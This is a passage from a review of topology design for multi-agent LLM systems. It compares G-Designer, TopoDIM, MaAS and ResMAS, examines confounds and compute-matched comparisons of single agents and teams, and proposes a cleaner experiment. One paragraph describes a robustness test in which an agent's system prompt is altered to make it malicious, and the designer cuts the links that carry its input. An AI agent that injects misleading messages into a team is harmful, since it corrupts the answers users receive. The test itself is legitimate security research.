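On average, G-Designer scores 2.8 points higher than debate, the best fixed structure. It scores 5.4 points higher than the average fixed structure, so about half of that lead comes from including weaker structures in the average. The lead is one question on MMLU and less than one question on AQuA. The gains are large only on GSM8K and HumanEval, and on HumanEval the lead shrinks to 4 points against MetaGPT.

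The table also casts doubt on the reason for having a designer at all. Among the chain, star, tree and complete graph, the complete graph came first on all six tests. A developer who always chose it would have lost nothing by ignoring the task. (Shen and colleagues, testing GPT-4o, found that the complete graph had the lowest average of their fixed graphs, so this isn't a general rule either.)

G-Designer's gain of almost ten points over a single agent on GSM8K is hard to explain by links alone. The single agent scored 85.4%, and the five graphs from chain to random all scored within about a point of that. Reading the question seems to matter, because G-Designer scored 90.3% without its question node, the same as debate. Its whole lead over debate therefore depended on that node. The gain was much smaller when other researchers later tested G-Designer with Gemma 3 12B. That model scored 87.4%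 alone, which left about as much room to improve, but G-Designer raised the score to only 90.3%.

Progressive-hint prompting also did well without a graph. It gives a single model its own earlier answers as hints, and it scored 95.5% on GSM8K and averaged 88.2% over the six tests. That average is higher than that of any fixed structure in the table and 1.7 points below G-Designer's.

The saving in tokens depends on the number of agents. On GSM8K, G-Designer used 8.5 million tokens including training, compared with 9.8 million for the complete graph. The table shows a separate test on MMLU with GPT-3.5:

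| | 5 agents: accuracy | Prompt tokens | 20 agents: accuracy | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 70.6% | 0.35 million | 72.0% | 1.38 million |
| Complete graph | 71.9% | 0.55 million | 72.5% | 5.65 million |
| G-Designer | 73.2% | 0.45 million | 77.8% | 1.85 million |

With 20 agents, G-Designer used a third as many tokens as the complete graph and answered about eight more of the 153 questions correctly. The chain used fewer tokens at both team sizes.

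Zhang and colleagues also attacked one of the five agents by changing its system prompt. G-Designer lost 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.5 on GSM8K, while some fixed structures lost up to 11 on MMLU. They attribute G-Designer's robustness to its ability to detect malicious input and remove the links that carry it. This is plausible because G-Designer takes the agents' profiles as input, but G-Designer might offer less protection against an agent whose profile looks normal.

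### Does each task have its own best structure?

The position paper *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a graph, a debate, a chain and a star on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4o. (This is a different group from those behind COOP² and the study of self-correction.) Accuracy varied by up to 10% between structures, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that different tasks may require different structures.

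The paper doesn't report the number of agents, the number of repeated runs, or any measure of error, so it can't show that the changes in ranking aren't due to chance. Chance can produce large gaps on a small test. If four identical systems each had a 70% chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the best and worst would differ by about 7 points on average. The gap would be smaller if the systems always solved some problems and never solved others. On all 1,319 questions of GSM8K, at 85% accuracy, the expected gap is only 2 points. A 10-point gap would therefore be convincing on GSM8K but much less so on HumanEval, where structures a few points apart could easily swap ranks in a second run.

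### What other designers choose

Designers differ in how much they can change besides the links:

| System | What it chooses | Does it change prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune | which links to remove | no |
| G-Designer | links for each question | no |
| TopoDIM | links and the kind of exchange on each | each kind of link has its own instructions |
| MaAS | procedures to run for each question | yes |
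| ResMAS | links for a task and a budget | yes |

AgentPrune starts from a graph with links within and between rounds. Yang and colleagues describe it as learning which links are redundant and removing them all at once, to save tokens without losing accuracy. It cannot adapt the graph to each question.

MaAS, introduced in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), can build a much wider range of workflows. The paper shares several authors with G-Designer. MaAS assembles each workflow in layers from ready-made procedures, such as step-by-step reasoning, tool use and debate. In each layer, it scores the procedures for the question at hand and adds them, highest score first, until their total score passes a threshold. It can also stop early, which saves tokens on easy questions.

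One node of a MaAS workflow can contain a whole procedure, such as a debate, so a label like "chain" would describe little of the workflow. During training, a language model also criticizes and rewrites the prompts used in these procedures. MaAS reportedly scores 0.54% to 11.82% higher than earlier systems at 6% to 45% of their inference cost, but this gain combines the effects of structure, procedures and prompt wording.

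*TopoDIM* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer choose among three kinds of link. An agent can build on another's answer, send back criticism for the other to use in a second attempt, or debate with it before answering. All this happens in one pass instead of several rounds. The agents' roles stay fixed, but each kind of link has its own instructions, written by GPT-5, so the choice of links also changes what the agents are told to do.

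The only fixed multi-agent structure in their comparison is LLM-Debate, so the results don't show whether TopoDIM would beat the best of several. The table gives accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B, with total tokens in parentheses where reported:

| | LiveCodeBench (360 problems) | MMLU-Pro (153) | AIME (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.6% | 74.5% | 74.8% |
| LLM-Debate | 82.9% (18.4 million) | 75.5% (10.2 million) | 75.4% |
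| G-Designer | 85.6% (8.6 million) | 79.1% (5.5 million) | 78.6% |
| TopoDIM with random links | 82.5% | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| TopoDIM | 87.3% (4.7 million) | 80.1% (1.6 million) | 80.3% |

Over six tests, TopoDIM beat debate by 3.5 points with this model, 3.2 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.2 with Gemma 3 12B. It used 74% to 84% fewer tokens than debate on the two tests with token counts. The 46% token saving in the paper's abstract is for MMLU-Pro and compares TopoDIM with the rival designer that used the fewest tokens.

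The row with random links is more informative about structure because it keeps the agents and the three kinds of exchange but assigns links at random. It scores about the same as debate. The learned graph scores 4 to 5 points higher, which is about 17 more problems on LiveCodeBench, 6 on MMLU-Pro and 2 on AIME. This is some of the better evidence that choosing links well can help. However, part of that choice comes from GPT-5, which supplies an initial graph. When Sun and colleagues replaced that initial graph with a fully connected one, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points.

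### Designing for resilience

*ResMAS* optimizes resilience instead of accuracy. In every round, each agent gives a random answer with probability p. If F(p) is the system's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

which is average accuracy over all error rates as a share of accuracy without errors. A single agent whose random answers are always wrong has a resilience of 0.5. A system that only ever guesses has a resilience of 1, because faults can't make it any worse, so a high value does not imply a good system.

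Measuring R for one graph of ten agents can take hours, so the researchers trained a graph neural network to predict, from the graph and the problem, whether the system would answer correctly at each of five error rates. They then used these predictions to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to generate resilient graphs with a given number of agents and links.

The predictor was right on 86% of held-out examples, but the paper doesn't report how well a predictor would do without the graph. The error rate and the difficulty of the problem might be enough to get most cases right, so the result isn't clear evidence that a graph predicts resilience. The held-out examples also came from the same small collection of random graphs as the training examples.

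In the second stage, GPT-4o-mini rewrites each agent's prompt using the neighbours' prompts and cases where the neighbours corrected or misled the agent. One resulting prompt includes an instruction to use valid insights but remain wary of misleading information. This resembles the Challenger instruction, which had helped a faulty chain recover performance without new links.

The table gives resilience with agents running on Qwen2.5-32B. Each figure is an average, calculated from the published scores, over nine combinations of 10 to 20 agents and 10 to 60 links:

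| Method | What it optimizes | Hard maths | MMLU-Pro | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | links | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.738 |
| OPRO | prompts, on a random graph | 0.801 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| TextGrad | prompts, on a random graph | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| GPTSwarm | both | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.751 |
| ResMAS | both | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.805 |

On maths and MMLU-Pro, improved prompts on a random graph did far better than the original prompt on a designed graph. On chess, the two did equally well. ResMAS beat the best prompt-only method by 0.03 on maths and MMLU-Pro and by 0.07 on chess. This lead includes the benefit of both its prompt method and its graph.

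The comparison is somewhat unfair to designed links, because G-Designer is meant mainly to improve accuracy. To meet the limit on links, the researchers kept only G-Designer's most probable links. In their example with ten agents, this left some agents isolated, although those agents still voted. In a cleaner test, the researchers removed one stage of ResMAS at a time, replacing it with either a random graph or the original prompts. Resilience fell in every case, so both stages contribute.

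Tripling the number of links in ResMAS's graphs, with the number of agents unchanged, raised resilience by less than 0.01 on average, even though resilience had generally risen with the number of links in the earlier random graphs. ResMAS's training reward included a bonus for using every link allowed, but the system was free to choose how to arrange them. In the published example, every agent has the same number of links, so there is no hub whose failure would affect most of the other agents.

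### Designers on unfamiliar tasks

G-Designer and TopoDIM were each trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark, so their results show only that 40 or 80 examples of a task can help a program choose graphs for more of the same task. The test in which Kim and colleagues picked the best architecture 87% of the time had the same limitation. These methods would give little help to someone designing a system for a new kind of task with no results from it.

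ResMAS trained its graph generator on maths, exam questions and chess, then used it without further training to design graphs for HumanEval, a programming test. The resulting systems were more resilient than those designed by competing methods. But the researchers optimized the prompts again on HumanEval examples, so only the graphs transferred, and prompts had influenced results more than graphs on two of the three original tasks. The graphs also worked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, again with new prompts. MaAS reportedly transfers between benchmarks too, but it had learned prompts and procedures as well as structure.

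Transfer may succeed because the generator has learned how a task's properties determine the best graph, or because it has learned a graph that works well for almost any task, such as one that spreads links evenly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the generator the wrong task description, for example by requesting a graph for chess and using it for programming. If resilience stayed the same, the task description would have contributed nothing. The same test should include the fixed graph that did best on the training tasks, with the same prompts and number of links, because a designer could use that graph without a generator.

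## What differs between compared systems besides their structure

When researchers change the structure of a multi-agent system, they usually change something else too. Turning a chain into a star creates a central agent, which needs its own instructions. Agents in a fully connected team process more text than agents in a ring, so the team costs more to run. If the second change also affects the score, it is a confound, and researchers can't attribute the result to structure alone.

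### Eleven experiments compared

| Experiment | Varied on purpose | Held fixed | Changed along with structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues on faulty agents | system, task, model, fault | share of each message altered | prompts, roles, number of agents, mix of tasks |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | workflow, fault, model | tasks, software framework | faults spare the added link; the hierarchy has fewer agents |
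| Chataigner and colleagues | graph, biased position | five agents, questions | vote or single decider; whether agents answer before reading |
| *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* | graph, environment | requests, specialists' jobs | an extra orchestrator; who sees the full goal |
| Yu and colleagues, NetSafe | graph, task | six agents, number of turns, no vote | how many agents hear the attacker |
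| Li and colleagues | density | first answers, six agents, vote | amount of text read |
| Huang and colleagues on calibration | structure | pool of agents, vote | number of model calls |
| Qian and colleagues, MacNet | graph, number of actors | model | number of critics |
| Parks and Alharthi | structure | model, task | agents, model calls, aggregation rule |
| Yang and colleagues, COOP² | structure, team size, model | real-time limit | time left for acting |
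| Kim and colleagues | architecture, model, benchmark | prompts, tools | number of agents, tokens, aggregation rule |

The comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues came closest to changing only the links between agents, followed by the comparison of sequential and flat workflows in *When Messages Go Wrong*. The results differ on how much structure matters. Density made no clear difference in ordinary debate, but one extra link made a large difference when evidence went missing.

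### How each difference can change a result

Earlier examples illustrate most of these confounds. The experiments by Chataigner and colleagues show the effects of the aggregation rule and the fault's position, and the repaired chain of Huang and colleagues shows the effect of prompts. In MacNet, the number of agents can differ between graphs of the same nominal size. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, changing the task reversed the ranking of the star and the chain.

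Shared memory is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in a communication diagram. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares workflows run by separate agents with the same workflows run by one model that plays every role in a single conversation. If each role received the same text as the corresponding separate agent, the two versions would behave identically, because they use the same model. But in the experiments, each role in the single conversation also had access to all the earlier messages.

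Running a workflow as a single conversation raised one score and lowered another. With Qwen3 8B, one workflow's score on the HumanEval programming test rose from 86.8% to 90.5%. With GPT-4o mini, the score of a workflow for HotpotQA fell from 72.1 to 68.4 out of 100. The order of the roles stayed the same, so these changes of about four points came from what the model could read.

The software can also increase token use and lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with structure. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, agents in the same four roles planned a trip in two frameworks, using the same model and tools. LangGraph, where the developer fixes the order of work, used 4 model calls and 183 tokens. CrewAI, where agents delegate to one another, used 7 calls and 3,140 tokens. In a separate test, some frameworks' required planning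 formats lowered accuracy by up to 32 points because the models reasoned soundly but wrote plans that did not fit the format.

### What counts as equal computation

Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls. A vote among five independent answers takes 5, so it uses much less compute with the same number of agents.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate. Let K agents debate for T rounds, and let r be the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the K − 1 other answers. The debate then costs as much as

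KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this is 15 + 20 = 35.

The term K(K − 1) is the number of directed links, so the same reasoning applies to other graphs. A ring of five agents has 10 directed links and uses as many tokens as 25 answers, while a star has 8 and uses as many as 23. The two systems therefore use different amounts of computation even with the same number of agents and rounds. Equalizing the tokens would mean giving the star more agents or more rounds, which would also confound the comparison.

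Tokens are also only one possible measure of the resources a system uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to external tools. A comparison is unlikely to match all six. Yang and Shi found in a pilot that their single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have counted the team's rereading of the same prompts, so Yang and Shi matched the tokens written.

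An unequal comparison can still be informative if the losing system had more of the chosen resource. If a single agent matches a team while using no more of that resource, the team has shown no advantage at that level of use. If the team wins, the result counts as a gain from coordination only if the single agent had at least as much of the resource available.

### One agent and several at the same budget

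The most detailed matched comparison is by Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They used two sets of questions that require several facts in succession and four models: Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. A single agent could spend the whole budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Each team divided the same budget among its members. The table gives average accuracy over the models and question sets:

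| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Sequential steps | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

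The ranking of the systems depends on the token budget. With 100 tokens, debate scores 8 points higher than the single agent, though Tran and Kiela note that no system can reason usefully with so few. With 1,000, the single agent scores 3 points higher than debate, and with 10,000 the two score nearly the same. The system with a judge ranks last at 100 tokens but above the sequential team at 10,000.

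The budgets were also upper limits, so systems could use different amounts. In one analysis with a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens, while a sequential team used 480 to 570. The team still scored lower, so higher token use can't explain the single agent's lead.

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents write their messages from the context they have read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does. An ideal single agent with the full context could write the same messages and make the same decision, so it can always do at least as well as the team.

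Real models don't use their context perfectly. The sequential team overtook the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences. Teams may therefore have an advantage on badly corrupted input, though Tran and Kiela tested this with only one model.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a matched test of debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On 250 exam questions, five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but debate showed no visible benefit to justify the extra tokens.

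Replacing the messages in the debate with messages about other questions lowered accuracy only to 55.0%, so the content of the real messages seems to have added little. The debate ended with all agents agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also designed a task that divides the evidence among five agents, which must choose one of four candidates. The facts that all five share favour the wrong candidate. Each agent also has two of six further facts, which favour the right one.

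Debate got 18.2% of these right. A vote over 30 answers from agents that each saw only part of the evidence used nearly the same number of tokens and got 1.0% right. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing. The agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of cases. Communication can help when evidence is divided, but here giving one agent all the facts worked much better, scoring 92.5%.

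*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A program improved the prompts for both systems under an equal limit on model calls. The team completed 76.9% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, and the single agent completed 75.4%.

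The title is a little misleading, because the two systems had equal budgets only during the search for better prompts. In the final test, the team used 32.2 calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0. Their results differed on just 16 tasks, of which the team won 9 and the single agent won 7. The 95% confidence interval for the team's advantage is about −4 to +7 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

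Other evidence favours teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares them with voting over independent answers at similar levels of computation. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and mixture-of-agents, where later agents combine the answers of earlier ones, scored 2.7 points higher. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study, however, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote of equal cost, perhaps partly because the agents all ran on one small model.

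Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies is the broadest summary. It contains 474 comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent that either sampled several answers or had a matched limit on some resource. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and were ahead in about a quarter of the comparisons. Where the studies matched a resource, the average deficit was 1.2 points, and most of those comparisons come from Tran and Kiela. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so these averages don't describe the whole literature.

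### Judging systems at their natural cost

There is a good case for comparing systems as their developers intended them to run, even if some use more computation than others. A company choosing between two products cares about their accuracy, price and speed, and may not care whether the better one wins through coordination or extra computation. An equal token limit can also severely impair a system designed to use more, as it did when the agent teams in Yang and Shi's study ran out of tokens in the middle of conversations.

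Extra computation is also useful only if a system can use it to produce better answers. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single agent gained less than one point when its budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the best teams only caught up with it. If a team had kept improving over that range and overtaken the single agent, the comparison would still have been fair, because more tokens would barely have helped the single agent.

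Compared systems can also differ in speed. Five agents working in parallel for three rounds take only as long as three successive model calls, while one agent making the same 15 calls in sequence takes as long as all 15. A team could therefore be worth its higher price to a user who needs an answer quickly.

Comparing complete systems at their usual cost shows which one to buy, while comparing them on the same budget comes closer to showing whether the structure caused the gain. A graph of accuracy against cost for several sizes of each system can serve both purposes, provided it also includes the single agent with several samples or longer reasoning.

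### 302 cases of rare disease

An experiment needs enough cases to detect differences between structures, even when the confounds are small. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested four GPT-5.1-based systems on 302 published cases. An exact diagnosis earned full credit, and a closely related one earned half.

| Label | How it works | Model calls | Score | Right diagnosis mentioned |
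|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | gives one diagnosis | 1 | 48.5% | – |
| Hierarchical | a resident lists three, a senior keeps two, an attending physician picks one | 3 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Collaborative | three specialists answer independently and a chairman decides | 4 | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | a proposer and a critic argue and a judge decides | 4 | 27.3% | 44.0% |

Almasoud calls the hierarchical system the best. Its lead over the single agent is 1.5 points, or about four and a half cases' worth of credit. A score near 50% on 302 cases has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so this lead is well within chance. (The hierarchical system is also a chain of three agents, which Huang and colleagues would have called linear.)

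If the true scores were 50% and 48.5%, how many cases would it take to detect the difference? Treating each diagnosis as simply right or wrong, an experiment with separate cases for each system would have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level with

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.485 × 0.515) / 0.015² ≈ 17,400

cases per system.

Almasoud gave every system the same cases, which allows a more efficient paired analysis. Only the cases that exactly one system gets right help to separate two systems. If these make up a share d of all cases, the required number of cases is about 7.84d/0.015². Dylan and colleagues' two systems differed on 12% of tasks, which would imply about 4,200 cases. In one of Tran and Kiela's comparisons, the systems differed on 17% of questions, which would imply about 5,800. Almasoud doesn't report how often the diagnostic systems differed, but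 302 cases would be far too few at either rate.

The results for individual types of disease are even less certain, because the 33 categories average only nine cases each. The collaborative system's large lead on respiratory disease could come from just a few patients.

The adversarial system's loss of 21 points is much too large to be chance, but the critic's role, rather than the topology, may have caused it. Almasoud instructed the critic to find evidence against the diagnosis, however strong the diagnosis was. The loss was largest in some of the easiest categories, such as allergic disease, where the single agent scored 100% and the adversarial system 40%. One would expect this pattern if the critic's objections led the judge to reject correct answers.

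The judge's limited information is another possible cause. As the protocol is written, the judge reads the argument but not the patient's case, so it may have been unable to check the critic's claims. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the same four calls and changing one thing at a time, first allowing the critic to agree and then showing the judge the case. If the score recovered, the debate structure would not be the cause.

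### Different instructions for the same software reviewer

Nobody seems to have run that test on the diagnostic cases, but an experiment on software design comes close. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K, 2026) compared 12 systems on eight tasks, such as designing a billing service. Each system ran five times on each task, which makes 480 runs, though the paper reports 520. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and three other models scored them from 1 to 5. The final score gives the two Claude models twice the weight of GPT-OSS.

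| Structure | Version | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | single attempt | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| | revises its own work | 4.503 | $0.33 |
| Designer and reviewer | reviewer demands rewrites | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| | reviewer runs on another model | 4.606 | $0.27 |
| | reviewer runs on the same model | 4.493 | $0.42 |
| | reviewer accepts or rejects | 4.431 | $0.20 |
| Three designs and a merger | merger follows the scoring criteria | 4.326 | $0.34 |
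| | simple merge | 3.752 | $0.34 |
| | "dialectical" merge | 3.655 | $0.33 |

Two of the 12 systems have an adversarial reviewer. The system whose reviewer was told to demand rewrites ranked first, while the one whose reviewer was told to accept or reject ranked eighth. Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K go too far in attributing the difference entirely to the prompt, because the better system also cost twice as much per run. Still, the label "adversarial" clearly doesn't determine the result, which makes the critic's instructions a more likely cause of the failure in the diagnostic study.

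The three merging systems show how much the aggregation step can matter. In all three, one agent combines three independently generated designs, yet their scores span 0.67 points, compared with 0.28 for the nine systems without a merger. In the failed merges, the merger read about 25,000 tokens and wrote about 5,000, so it left out much of what made the original designs good. A merger with room for a longer answer might have done better with the same links between agents.

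The choice of system accounts for 64% of the variation in scores across all 12 systems, but only 14.5% when the three merging systems are excluded. The 14.5% still combines the effects of structure, prompts, models and cost, so structure alone could account for less.

The exact order of the top systems is uncertain. Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K write that all three evaluators ranked the rewrite system first, but only Claude Opus did. Claude Sonnet and GPT-OSS ranked the system with a reviewer on another model above it. GPT-OSS was also the reviewer in that system. No human experts checked the scores.

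### An experiment that would isolate structure

A better experiment could start from the protocol in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which replaces a single agent with a multi-agent workflow while keeping the model, tools, step limits and scoring the same. Each workflow still has its own roles and routing rules, so an experiment on structure would need to keep those constant too.

A comparison could connect five agents with the same model and prompt in five ways: a chain, a star, a ring, a fully connected network and Leavitt's Y. The chain, the star and the Y are the only trees that five agents can form, so including all three tests whether the label "tree" is informative. In the first of three rounds, each agent answers alone, and these answers are saved and reused as the starting point for all five networks. The agents exchange messages in the other two rounds.

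The researchers should determine the final answer in two ways, by majority vote and by taking one agent's last answer. Both methods can use the same conversations, so this needs no extra runs. Comparing the results will show whether the ranking of the graphs depends on the method.

No design can match every resource, so the comparison should be run under two budgets. In one, all graphs run for three rounds. In the other, all graphs use the same total number of tokens, which gives the sparser graphs extra rounds. A ranking that holds under both is unlikely to be due to differences in the amount of computation. Another set of runs should replace the agents' messages with ones about other questions, to test whether the content matters.

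The researchers should make each agent faulty in turn, once by having it give wrong answers and once by losing its messages. Because the agents are identical, many positions are equivalent, and the five graphs have only 11 distinct positions: 3 in the chain, 4 in the Y, 2 in the star, and 1 each in the ring and the fully connected network. The researchers should report both the average and the worst loss for each graph.

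The experiment would have 32 conditions: two kinds of fault at each of 11 positions, five graphs without faults, and five with irrelevant messages. With ten tasks of 300 questions each, the version with equal rounds would take 1.44 million model calls (32 conditions × 3,000 questions × 15 calls). If two graphs gave different results on 17% of questions, a paired comparison over all 3,000 could detect a difference of about two percentage points. The tasks should include some where every agent has the whole question, some that divide the evidence among agents, and some where agents can test their answers.

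This design leaves out authority, which is part of what "hierarchical" means. Researchers could give one agent a leader's instructions and place it at different positions in each graph, including an outer node of the star, to measure the effect of being in charge separately from the effect of being at the centre.

The last step is to predict results on unseen tasks. The researchers would hold out each of the ten tasks in turn and use the other nine to make two forecasts for it. Both forecasts would use the model and the single-agent baseline on the held-out task, but only one would use the structure label. A third forecast could add the graph's measurements and the position of the fault. The researchers would then compare the forecasts' average errors. This procedure provides only ten tests, however many questions each task contains, so adding tasks would help more than adding questions.
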